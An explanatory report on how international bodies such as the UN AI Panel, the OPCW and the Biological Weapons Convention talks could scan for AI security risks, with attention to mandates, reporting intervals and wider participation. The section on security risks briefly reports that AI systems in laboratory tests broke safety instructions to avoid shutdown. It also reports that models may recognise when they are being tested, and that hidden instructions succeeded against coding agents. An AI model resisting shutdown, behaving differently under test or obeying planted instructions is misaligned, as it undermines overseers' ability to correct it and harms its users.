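# International horizon scanning for AI security risks, and how to include the perspectives of all countries

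## Foresight, horizon scanning and the problem AI poses for them

In international horizon scanning for AI security risks, bodies that serve many governments search systematically for early signs that artificial intelligence (AI) may endanger people or states. This is part of a wider practice called foresight, the organised study of several possible futures to improve present decisions. People who practise foresight try to find out which of today's plans would fail if events took an unexpected course, rather than predict what will happen.

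Horizon scanning is common. The OECD's working paper *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, and lists interpreting early signals as one of the difficulties. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries. Offices use the terms differently. In the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), written for British civil servants, "futures" means the whole field and "foresight" means applying particular methods. This report uses "foresight" for the whole field and "horizon scanning" for the part of it that looks for early signs of change.

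### One forged voice, from signal to decision

A real case shows how these terms relate. Someone used AI to clone the voice of a sitting head of state and sent out automated calls urging people not to vote in a primary election. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) (the "UN AI Panel"), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, describes the incident in its first report.

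To a scanning team, that call is a signal, an observation that may point to a coming change. The signal is weak because its meaning is still unclear. The call might be a one-off election trick, or an early case of a wider problem in which no government can trust a recording of another country's leader. According to the Government Office for Science, weak signals start out as background noise and become informative when someone connects them with other information. In this case, a team could connect the call with the 82 deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) of public figures in 38 countries that researchers identified between July 2023 and July 2024.

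The team might next make a forecast, which is a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date. In an invented example, the team gives a 10% chance that, before the end of 2028, some government will publicly confirm that it put troops on alert because of a forged recording. The wording is precise so that anyone can check in 2029 whether the event happened and, after enough such forecasts, judge how accurate the forecasters are.

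A scenario describes one possible future in detail, without claiming that it is the likely one. For example, two neighbouring countries dispute a border. Late one evening, a forged recording spreads in which one president orders an attack, and the other side's generals have an hour to decide whether to believe it. To avoid describing only one such future, the team can use a method from the British guide. They choose two uncertainties, consider two outcomes for each, and describe the four worlds that result from combining them. Here, the uncertainties might be whether experts can expose a fake within the hour and whether the two capitals have a working telephone line. A line that both sides trust helps even if the experts are too slow. That is a reason to set it up now, and the purpose of the exercise is to reach decisions like this.

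Scenarios are easy to confuse with forecasts, especially vivid ones, because a good story feels probable. According to the OECD's *Futures & Foresight*, foresight practitioners select signals for their power to challenge an organisation's view of the world, and leave measuring probability and impact to risk assessment. That separation does not fully suit a government with a limited budget, which will want to know how likely a danger is before it pays for protection. According to a summary in PreventionWeb's *Strategic foresight*, short-term forecasting of political and technological events involves real skill, but forecasting particular events five or more years ahead is not feasible. Governments therefore have to rely mainly on scenarios when looking that far ahead.

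### What counts as a security risk

In this report, "AI security risks" covers four kinds of danger. The most familiar is misuse by states, criminals or lone individuals. The UN AI Panel's list of misuses includes fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation and the malicious use of biotechnology by novices.

Attackers can also target AI systems themselves. They may corrupt the data a model learns from, or hide instructions in material the model will later read. Hidden instructions succeeded in up to 84% of attempts against widely used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision.

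AI can also cause harm that nobody intended, from ordinary accidents to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. In laboratory settings, researchers have seen AI systems break their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These findings do not show how often this would happen outside a laboratory, but the UN AI Panel also finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

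The last kind is instability between states: arms races, false alarms and retaliation against the wrong party. Eleonore Pauwels, then a research fellow at UN University, warned in a *UN Chronicle* essay, *How Can Multilateralism Survive the Era of Artificial Intelligence?* (United Nations, 2018), that fake videos of epidemics, cyberattacks or corrupt officials could lead to international escalation. Much of this instability falls outside the UN AI Panel's remit, because the General Assembly limited the Panel to non-military matters.

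Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. A forged presidential order, for example, is misuse by whoever made it, and it causes instability once a neighbouring country acts on it. A body that watches only for misuse or only for instability may notice the signal but misclassify it.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments need early signs most when they cannot wait for proof, and the UN AI Panel argues that they may not be able to wait with AI. Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time it exists, it may be too late for those decisions to help. The Panel calls this the evidence dilemma.

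Biological weapons are the starkest case. Studies show that AI is gradually lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and deploy engineered biological agents. But the Panel says that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberately created pandemic, are still poorly understood. Better experiments would reduce the uncertainty, but only an attack would settle the question for everyone.

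Acting early also has risks, which is why governments face a dilemma. A government may spend money and goodwill on rules against a danger that never arrives, or that arrives in a form the rules miss. At the launch of the Panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reported. The Panel itself is more guarded and calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", which is still somewhat more hopeful than its own evidence. It describes six obstacles to measuring what AI can do, including that models may recognise when they are being tested. It lists three responses (harder and more realistic tests, methods for looking inside models, and monitoring after release) and reports gaps in all three.

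Other technologies have outrun their regulators too. Three features of AI make the problem worse.

The obvious problem is the speed of both adoption and technical progress. The web took about 15 years to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months. The Panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, a body that scans once a year would find systems able to handle tasks three to eight times as long as at its previous scan. Experts have trouble predicting even near-term progress. Several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, significantly earlier than many experts had predicted.

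The concentration of AI development determines who sees a signal first. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. Private companies produced 91% of that year's notable models. The earliest signs of a dangerous ability will therefore usually appear inside a company, during tests that the company designed. Some disclosures are compulsory, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. By contrast, outsiders can freely examine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, but the developer cannot see what users do with these models or recall them.

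The third feature is general-purpose capability. A body scanning for threats from a particular poison can monitor a few chemicals and the factories that make them. A leading AI model is dual-use, meaning usable for both beneficial and harmful purposes, in a great many fields, and a single new release can change the risk in several of them. In spring 2026 frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, found large numbers of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old weakness in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Using such models, the makers of the Firefox browser went from about 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The fixes made Firefox safer, but an attacker with the same model could have found the same flaws. A scanning team looking only at capability could not have told whether a model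 was being used to fix flaws or exploit them.

### How foresight reached international security

The UN tried horizon scanning before the method was applied to AI. At Britain's initiative, the UN's political department gave the Security Council "horizon-scanning briefings" between 2010 and 2013, with notable breaks. *Instruments for Sustaining Peace* (Munro, 2023), a policy brief for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, presents them as one attempt to solve a persistent problem in which insights about the future may be readily available but the mechanisms for using them in decisions are missing.

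Pauwels's 2018 essay discusses AI in terms of convergence, the combination of AI with another technology to do what neither can do alone. Pauwels worried that many of these technologies were spreading beyond the control of states, while the UN works between states. Large companies might see little value in multilateral rules, and powerful governments might resist UN involvement, especially in military matters. Pauwels therefore proposed that the UN act as a bridge between "tech-leaders" and "tech-takers", and called for foresight that considered the problems of many different countries.

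*The new geopolitics of converging risks* (Pauwels, 2019) turned this into an institutional plan. The study, written for UN University, combined trend analysis and scenarios with a proposal for a Global Foresight Observatory for AI Convergence. A strategic foresight team inside the UN would convene public and private organisations, which would all use the same method. Their scenarios would inform the UN's strategies for preventing conflict. The diagnosis has held up well, but the harder part of the plan relied on the goodwill of the same companies and governments that the earlier essay had expected to hold back.

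Foresight then became more central to UN policy. The International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) describes foresight as one of the main pillars of *Our Common Agenda*, the Secretary-General's 2021 plan for reviving cooperation among states. In September 2025 the Security Council and the General Assembly both held meetings on AI. Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025) describes these meetings as part of a major UN effort to assess the technology and consider curbs on it. Several bodies now share the work, including the UN AI Panel and the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of scientists who advise the Secretary-General. The Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026) draws on 192 scientists and technologists and covers biotechnology, energy and environmental science as well as AI.

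### Why many countries, and in what order

People who want wide participation in this work give two main reasons. The first is that countries see different risks. The UN AI Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. Its example is an AI-powered scam in East Africa that runs through mobile-money platforms in local languages. A fraud investigator in Nairobi might soon come across a scam like this, which a test team working in English in California could easily miss. Most evidence on AI's effects also comes from high-income, English-language settings.

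The other reason is that countries have to accept the result. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) treats worldwide technical consensus as a precondition for any global commitment on AI harms, and points to the UN's climate panel as the model. Acceptance is harder to win on security, where, Munro notes, talk of future conflict can break taboos and bring accusations of warmongering. A warning that comes only from the countries that build the technology is also easy to dismiss as self-interest. According to a UN trade and development count that the Panel cites, 118 countries, most of them in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific), take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

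The two reasons can call for different people. The investigator who spots the scam is rarely the diplomat whose government must agree to act on it, so the question of who takes part comes up again at each stage of the work. The OECD cautions that perceiving change, making sense of it and acting on it form a continuous loop, and a real team will often double back. Even so, each of these steps relies on the ones before it:

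1. Choose the international body that will do the work, and write its mandate.
2. Decide what to scan, including the places where AI combines with technologies that states do not fully control.
3. Choose who takes part, and give every region real influence.
4. Gather signals from research, tests of AI models, incident reports and local observers.
5. Rate and rank the signals with a panel of experts, since no body can follow up all of them.
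6. Build scenarios and run exercises to find out what the leading risks would mean in practice.
7. Estimate probabilities where the events are close and definite enough, and check how earlier predictions turned out.
8. Bring the warnings to states in a form on which they can act.

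## Choosing the international body and writing its mandate

No international body has the job of scanning for every AI security risk. Several cover some of these risks, and their founding documents set what each may look at, whom it answers to and how often it reports. Governments that want earlier warning can widen one of these mandates, get existing bodies to work together, or set up a new body.

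Five efforts matter most at present. The UN AI Panel published its first report in July 2026. The Scientific Advisory Board has advised the UN Secretary-General since 2023. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN, launched its Science and Technology Watchtower in October 2025, which UNIDIR (2026) describes as a horizon-scanning project for disarmament. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning those weapons, has its own scientific advisory board, and a working group of that board wrote the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Around 100 experts write it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the second edition came out in February 2026.

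| Body | Mandate | Independence | Access to information | Funding | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel | Yearly evidence reports on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military domain | 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from governments | Published research and whatever companies disclose | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | All UN member states, through a yearly Global Dialogue |
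| Scientific Advisory Board | Advice on science and technology of every kind | Scientists serve at the Secretary-General's invitation | Published research and surveys of scientists | Support from the Secretary-General's office | The Secretary-General and UN leadership |
| UNIDIR's Watchtower | Developments that bear on weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms and information technology | Researchers at an autonomous institute, on a fixed-term project | Published research and expert networks | European Union, for three years | Disarmament diplomats and policymakers |
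| OPCW's board | Science that affects the Chemical Weapons Convention | Experts write the findings; the Director-General sets the questions and decides whether to endorse | Published research, invited speakers and briefings from inspection staff | For the AI group, the European Union and the United States | The Director-General, then the treaty's member states |
| International AI Safety Report | Evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI | Experts write the text; governments nominate an advisory panel | Published research and companies' voluntary disclosures | Britain, which also provides the secretariat | Governments that attend the AI summits |

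### Access, money and overlap

None of the five bodies can make an AI company hand over its test results. This matters because some of the most promising ways to find hidden dangerous behaviour involve examining a model's internal workings. The UN AI Panel points out that outsiders can use these methods on closed models only if developers give trusted evaluators deeper access. Four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. They may know things that their colleagues do not, but their employers have an interest in what the Panel writes.

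The OPCW comes closest to having a right to information. States that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare certain chemicals and facilities, and inspectors check the declarations. But these rules date from a time when making a weapon meant acquiring a plant and raw materials, so they don't require companies to declare software they sell for planning chemical reactions.

Rich countries provide almost all the money for these bodies. In the Panel's first report, its secretariat thanked three governments and a private fund, and wrote that the Panel could not have done its work without them. The European Union and the United States paid for the OPCW's working group, and China hosted one of its meetings. There is no evidence that any donor influenced a finding. To safeguard the Panel's independence, the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content, although UN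 University manages them. Still, a government that dislikes a warning can point to who paid for it. Project funding is also temporary, and the Watchtower will close in late 2028 unless the European Union renews its support.

The five also overlap more than the table shows. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN AI Panel, and the Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its central statements, including the evidence dilemma. A warning that appears in both therefore does not amount to two independent confirmations. The overlap did help the Panel, which had only three months between its first meeting and its first report and could hardly have reviewed the whole field from scratch.

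### What resolution 79/325 leaves out

The General Assembly created the UN AI Panel in 2025 with resolution 79/325, which limits the Panel's activities to "the non-military domain". The same limit applies to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly meeting of governments where the Panel presents its work. Neither can therefore cover military AI or autonomous weapons. The Panel concludes that the limit also excludes malicious use of chemical and biological technologies, so far as that use concerns the military domain.

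The Panel can therefore study how a terrorist or a lone individual might use AI to make a biological weapon, but not how an army might do so. Yet the early signs of both are mostly the same. For example, if a new model is good at planning how to produce a toxin, a scanning team sees the model and its test scores, but doesn't know who will use the model and may never find out.

The exclusion probably made the resolution easier to pass, since states guard their military programmes closely. It also creates an ambiguity that the resolution does not resolve. For example, an intelligence service that poisons a dissident abroad acts for a state but is not obviously "military".

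The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its use. In February 2026, five European governments announced that their investigations had found that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was killed with epibatidine, a toxin that occurs in a South American frog and can also be made in a laboratory. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explained that the substance's origin and method of production are irrelevant, because any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm. On that reading, the treaty already covers poisons designed with AI, whoever designs them.

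Other bodies do cover some of what the Panel must leave out, though unevenly:

- **Chemical weapons.** The OPCW can examine the danger from states and individuals alike. Its working group noted, however, that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.
- **Biological weapons.** The Biological Weapons Convention has no scientific body at all. Its members are still negotiating one.
- **Nuclear and conventional weapons.** The Watchtower has an expert network for each, and another for chemical and biological weapons. It has announced none for information technology, although that is within its scope.
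- **Military AI in general.** A series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, began in the Netherlands in 2023 and led to a global commission. It promotes good practice and does not scan for threats.

The International AI Safety Report also helps, because it discusses chemical and biological misuse and is not bound by the resolution. But a group of governments that attend AI summits commissioned it, and most countries were not involved.

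States could ask the General Assembly to widen the Panel's mandate, but that would reopen a resolution that was hard to negotiate and might leave the Panel with a weaker mandate than it has now. It would be safer to leave the resolution alone and have the Panel, the Watchtower and the OPCW exchange signals regularly, so that when the Panel has to drop a finding, someone else can pursue it. The chemical treaty is the better model for a new body, whose mandate might be "to identify AI developments that could help anyone cause mass harm with chemicals, pathogens or cyber tools". The word "anyone" would let the scanners examine a danger without first having to guess who might use it.

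### The OPCW's working group on AI

The OPCW has completed an international scan of AI under a weapons treaty, and the record is detailed enough to follow from start to finish.

The OPCW's board had followed the subject for more than a decade. In 2012 it noted the growth of databases of biologically active chemicals. It held a workshop in Brazil on new technologies in 2017, covered AI in part of a section of its 2018 review of science, and spent two days on AI in chemistry in 2022. The Director-General met ten outside experts in April 2024 and announced a temporary working group in July, on the board's recommendation (OPCW, 2025). In October, 190 people from 46 member states attended a conference on AI in Rabat, which Morocco co-hosted. The working group started on 1 January 2025 and had one year to finish its work.

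The Director-General asked the group to examine six technical areas, from software that plans chemical reactions to simulations for training inspectors. For each, members had to say what AI now made possible, what still limited it, and which outside factors might speed up or slow down its adoption. The group also had to answer questions about the treaty. It had to identify red flags that could reveal misuse, judge which AI tools were mature enough for the OPCW to use, and consider how AI would change the chemical industry and the work of inspectors. It also had to look for existing safeguards that the OPCW could use or develop.

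The group's 15 members came from 14 countries and worked in universities, industry and the armed forces, as well as on the board. They split into four subgroups, whose leaders came from Australia, South Korea, South Africa and Austria. The whole group met twice in the Netherlands and once in Shanghai. The Shanghai meeting took place at a centre for AI cooperation among the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025). Between meetings, members talked online every two weeks from March to November. They heard 26 presentations: 13 from invited experts, ten from members and three from OPCW staff, who explained what inspectors need and what limits them. All members had to agree on every finding and recommendation.

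In the past, a would-be poisoner needed skills that came only from practice, such as rescuing a failed reaction or producing a larger batch. The group found that AI tools now help users choose a route to a chemical and the conditions for each step, which makes planning easier. Some vendors do little or nothing to check who is using these tools. However, a computer alone is not enough to make a nerve agent, because planning software does not supply equipment or raw materials.

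The group paid particular attention to laboratories that need few people. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment. One study by the research organisation RAND identified 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment. Inspectors have traditionally looked for specialists and equipment in the same place as the person who wants the weapon. The group warned that automation could change those indicators.

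The group based these conclusions on published research and expert presentations. It ran no experiments to measure how much an AI tool helps a novice, and it avoided speculative, long-term possibilities. Its report is therefore useful for deciding what the OPCW should watch, but of little use for estimating how likely an attack is.

The group makes 16 recommendations. The most useful for horizon scanning concern things an early-warning team can observe. The group wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell planning tools, with special attention to those that do not verify users. It also wants the OPCW to work with experts from member states on a list of signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries. Another recommendation is to pair countries that are advanced in AI with countries that are not, to share training and technical help. But half of the recommendations are about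 the OPCW's own staff and AI tools, such as a secure chatbot, training simulations and software to process declarations. A working group whose mandate covers both threats and office technology will spend much of its time on the technology.

By 10 March 2026 the report was on the OPCW's website, but the board still had to formally adopt it, and the Director-General then had to endorse it. That week, the OPCW's staff briefed the Executive Council, the 41 member states that oversee the organisation's work. According to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026), 18 delegations made statements, including Morocco, Algeria, Rwanda and Tanzania. The Council took no decision on the matter. The board's next session was due on 5–8 May, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025).

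The statements show where the disagreement lies. The European Union (2026) welcomed the report and asked for a process that involves every member state, outside experts and civil society. India (2026) took note of the recommendations, a cooler diplomatic phrase than "welcomed", and called for consultations among states before anyone carried them out. It asked what the plans would cost, how the OPCW would protect data and whether people would stay in charge of inspections. It also promoted a voluntary collection of shared AI tools that several states had endorsed at a summit in India the month before, and argued that all member states should benefit fairly from the technology.

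India was concerned about control, money and access, but did not dispute that AI could make chemical weapons easier to develop. A body that wants support from the Global South will have to address those concerns. The twinning proposal is a start, but it depends on countries volunteering.

The group finished on schedule largely because it needed little permission. The Director-General could create it without a vote and choose its questions. Its members assessed the science and left political considerations to the Director-General and the member states, as Hotchkiss and Mousannif told states in April 2026 in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The drawback of this arrangement is that no state has to do anything in response.

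### The Biological Weapons Convention's missing science body

States in the Biological Weapons Convention have had a much harder time. The 1972 treaty bans biological weapons but has no organisation like the OPCW and no system for checking whether members comply. Talks on a binding agreement to strengthen it collapsed in 2001. In 2022 the members agreed to try again, set up a working group on seven topics, and proposed two mechanisms, one to review developments in science and technology and another to promote international cooperation and assistance.

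Four years later neither exists. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings for a network of non-governmental organisations, describes the negotiations in CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) and *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). His daily notes are one observer's account, and much of the bargaining took place in private, but they show clearly where the talks got stuck.

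The basic obstacle is the working group's consensus rule, which lets any one of the treaty's members block a decision. Guthrie writes that the vast majority supported the direction of the draft, and names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also blocked agreement on particular points. In February 2026 it wanted to delete every mention of fair geographical and gender representation among the experts. In August, Niger proposed wording that would require the membership to reflect all regions, and the United States was the only delegation that did not accept a solution.

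States also disagreed about how independent the experts should be. The plan has a large Review Group and a smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 members. If a committee member leaves, either the chair or that member's government could name the replacement. Many delegations preferred the chair, because members might look like government representatives if governments could replace them. States also disagreed about reports. Some delegates spoke of "substantive" reports and others of "factual" ones, without defining either. Guthrie took a substantive report to contain conclusions and recommendations, and a factual one only to summarise a discussion, including the disagreements. By those definitions, a body restricted to factual reports could tell states that its experts had discussed AI-designed viruses, but could not advise states to be concerned about them.

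The plan for choosing committee members was also circular. The mechanism's chair was to draw up a list of members before the 2027 Review Conference, the five-yearly meeting that would approve the list. But only the Review Conference can create the mechanism, so there is no chair until then. Guthrie suggests a one-off arrangement for the start.

The hardest disputes are over trade in biological equipment and have little to do with science advice. Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell to them, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves. States have argued over this for decades, and they cannot move ahead with the science body until they find wording for it, because the two mechanisms are politically tied together. Negotiators even reordered paragraphs so that the two texts would mirror each other. India's statement at the OPCW also linked security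 to access to technology, though less strongly.

Delegations made real progress at the session of 17–21 August 2026. They agreed that the science body's Review Group would report every year and that each Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. They also agreed that the body could set up temporary working groups, and on how to fill vacancies on the Reporting Committee. By the end, 93.5% of the draft had formal or informal agreement. That figure overstates the progress, because the part still open includes the role of consensus inside the new mechanisms and the powers of the treaty's annual meeting, which the chair had set aside because views were so far apart. Under the rules of the negotiation, agreement on a paragraph also lapses if the whole document fails.

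The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. If states agree there, the Review Conference can set up the mechanism in 2027. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, has suggested that some decisions take effect immediately, because they might otherwise have to wait until the following conference in 2032. Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, fears that "the whole process risks imploding" if states fail to agree. Some delegates have begun privately discussing moving the work to another forum. Guthrie mentions the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no technology-sharing clause for states to dispute.

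Smaller countries had trouble following the talks. Donors paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend in August, but when the chair divided the talks into parallel groups, some delegations with only one person available said they could not follow everything. Under the consensus rule, a small state has the same veto as any other, but it still needs enough staff to help write the text.

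### Scientific independence and political ownership

Both treaties raise the question of how much say governments should have over the scientists who advise them. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), he argues that the science loses its credibility if governments interfere too much, but that governments see no reason to use the results if they have no part in the science.

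The UN's panels on climate and biodiversity give governments defined roles. Governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. Governments find the resulting reports hard to disown. The process is also slow, taking six to seven years for a climate assessment and about three for a biodiversity assessment. Approval of the climate panel's work has become harder as the subject has become more political.

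The UN AI Panel is much more independent. According to Oweke, developing countries asked during the negotiations for a modest link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and for a larger role in nominating experts. Countries of the Global North firmly opposed any channel for government influence, reasonably fearing that governments could use it to pressure the Panel. But the proposal, as Oweke describes it, would not have let governments approve the findings. Countries with no frontier AI companies and few AI researchers have few other ways to influence what the Panel studies, while independence suited countries that already had many experts in the field.

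Governments agreed more easily that the Panel should be independent of technology companies and of the UN's own agencies, which compete for money and mandates. They wanted a wider group of UN bodies to help run the secretariat, rather than the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone. That office coordinates the secretariat, but staff from several other agencies take part.

Oweke also criticises the resolution as vague. It does not specify how the Panel should decide its rules of procedure, because governments could not agree on detailed principles. The climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Negotiators on the biological weapons treaty want experts to declare conflicts of interest, but have not settled what should happen to those who don't. Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees,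 thinks the threat to their reputation is enough to make most experts careful.

A panel can be independent of governments without being neutral. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares four official definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design. The UN AI Panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio argues that this wording is a political choice, because it draws attention to what the system does and away from the people who built it that way.

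The criticism is fair when applied to the definition but less convincing when applied to the whole report, which attributes many decisions about training data, safeguards and release to private companies. Salvaggio quotes a passage in which the Panel blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. Salvaggio also attributes the wording to Bengio's concern with AI that escapes human control, but 40 people agreed on the text, and there could be more ordinary explanations.

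The definition of AI affects what horizon scanners record. A team that thinks of AI as systems that learn and act will mainly record what new models can do, while one that includes the developers will also record when a company weakens a safeguard, stops checking its customers' identities or releases a model's parameters. These actions often signal risk earlier than a new ability does, and some can still be reversed. A mandate should therefore explicitly cover developers and deployers.

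Experience so far favours involving governments in choosing the questions and responding to the findings, but not in writing the findings. States would choose some of the questions, with a guaranteed share for countries that have no frontier AI. Experts would then write the findings without needing anyone's approval, and states would have to reply publicly by a fixed date, even if only to explain why they will do nothing. The OPCW's Director-General already publishes a formal response to the board's reports, as the OPCW (2025) did after the board's session that April. Member states have no comparable duty and may well resist one. Governments that choose the questions can also still avoid embarrassing subjects, and Guthrie notes that the way a question is put can strongly influence the advice. Experts should therefore be free to add questions of their own.

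### How often the body should report

A mandate also has to set a reporting interval, and the usual intervals are long for AI. If an ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *t*/*d* in the *t* months between reports.

The UN AI Panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The table shows the formula's results for both ends of that range.

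| Time between reports | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | If it takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 36 months | about 500 times | about 35 times |

At the faster rate, if systems can handle three-hour tasks when one annual report comes out, they will handle 24-hour tasks, or three working days' worth, by the next. A government that planned around the first report would be prepared only for systems that can do an afternoon's work. The bottom row uses the biodiversity panel's cycle. Its numbers are not a prediction, since no one knows whether the trend will last three years, but they show why that cycle would not work here.

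The calculation has limits even for a single year. It covers only software tasks, and abilities in other fields may grow more slowly. A system that works eight times as long also does not pose eight times the danger, because some risks barely change until a system can complete a whole attack by itself, and then rise sharply. That rise could come at any point between two reports, which is another reason to avoid long gaps. Test scores can also change a lot between reports. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the UN AI Panel.

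Evidence also goes out of date before anyone reads it. The OPCW's working group held the last of its regular online meetings in November 2025, and the board's next session was due in May 2026. Over those six months, the length of tasks AI systems can complete would have grown between 1.8 and 2.8 times. The UN AI Panel works faster, and the interval between its first two reports will be slightly shorter than a year. Its next annual report is to inform the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Over those ten months, task length would still grow between 2.7 and 5.7 times.

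States can also use the formula to choose the interval between reports. Suppose they decide they can tolerate a threefold change from one report to the next. With a doubling time of seven months, they need a report every 11 months, so an annual one is nearly enough; with a doubling time of four months, they need one about every six months. Because the doubling time may change, a mandate should not fix the interval permanently. It could require a full report every year, a short update every six months, and a notice within, say, 30 days of a model passing a danger threshold the body has set in advance.

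Frequent reporting has drawbacks. Oweke notes that the briefs the UN AI Panel can issue between annual reports get less scientific scrutiny than the reports themselves. More documents also mean more reading for ministries that may have one official working on AI. That official may have to read in a foreign language, because the Panel put its executive summary online in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French. A two-page update that reaches every government in a language its officials use would help most countries more than another long report.

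## Deciding what to scan when AI combines with technologies states do not control

Even with a precise mandate, a scanning team cannot watch everything. AI is changing biology, drones, sensors, software and many other fields, and in most of them companies, universities and hobbyists do much of the work. The team has to choose which combinations of AI and other technologies to scan. It helps to ask first how each technology left government control, because that largely determines who can still prevent harm and where warning signs would appear.

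### Four ways a technology escapes state control

Some technologies are hard for states to control because private firms build them. Frontier AI is an obvious example, since companies decide which safeguards to add and when to release a model. But a government can regulate companies on its own territory, so it is mainly other governments that lack control. According to the UN AI Panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Other governments therefore have to request cooperation from most of the important developers, which the US and Chinese governments can summon.

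Other technologies spread because people can copy them. Anyone can download an open-weight model or a file for a 3D printer, pass it on and keep using it after the original disappears. In 2013 the US government made an American group take down its files for a printable pistol, but by then many people had copies.

A third route is to buy the technology as a service. For example, companies sell made-to-order DNA and run experiments for customers in cloud laboratories. The buyer doesn't need the equipment that export controls traditionally track. However, a service is easier to monitor than a file, because the seller sees each order and can refuse it. There are only 15 known operators of cloud laboratories, so a scanning team could contact them all.

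Finally, a technology may run on infrastructure in other countries. In the UN AI Panel's count, which leaves out secret clusters, 90% of computing power is in the United States and China, and some 190 other countries share the rest. The supply chain for AI chips is even more concentrated. ASML in Europe, TSMC in East Asia and NVIDIA in the United States each hold 80% or more of the world market for one essential step in making the chips. The Panel mentions the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support". If a country's hospitals or tax office depend on a rented foreign model, the supplier's decision to cut off access is a security risk. A scanning team drawn from supplier countries might not think to list it.

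One project can combine several technologies that states do not control. Suppose a student downloads a protein-design model that a company has published, runs it on rented servers abroad and orders the resulting DNA from a firm in a third country. Nobody can recall the model, and the server company probably doesn't know what the student is computing, but the DNA firm sees the order. A scanning team should therefore start by finding out what share of DNA firms check their orders and whether that share is rising.

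### Open-weight models as a scanning problem

The UN AI Panel compares four degrees of openness, from proprietary models to projects in which outsiders can join the whole development process. Outsiders gain control gradually along this scale, but the Panel rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models and "almost none" for the other three. A scanning team judging the risk of misuse therefore mainly needs to know whether anyone can download the model.

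An open-weight model also leaves the team with less evidence, because no developer is counting suspicious requests. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so the team should assess what it can do without them.

The time to prepare is also short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models lag the best closed ones by four months. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of how models refuse dangerous biological requests, cites that estimate. Suppose a closed model passes a danger threshold and an open one matches it four months later. If the team reports once a year, and the closed model is equally likely to pass the threshold in any month, the open model will catch up before the next report two times out of three. With a report every six months, that happens one time in three. A notice within 30 days would leave about three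 months to prepare.

The four-month gap is an estimate for general ability and may differ by field. There may be no gap for specialised biology tools, because many developers publish them from the start.

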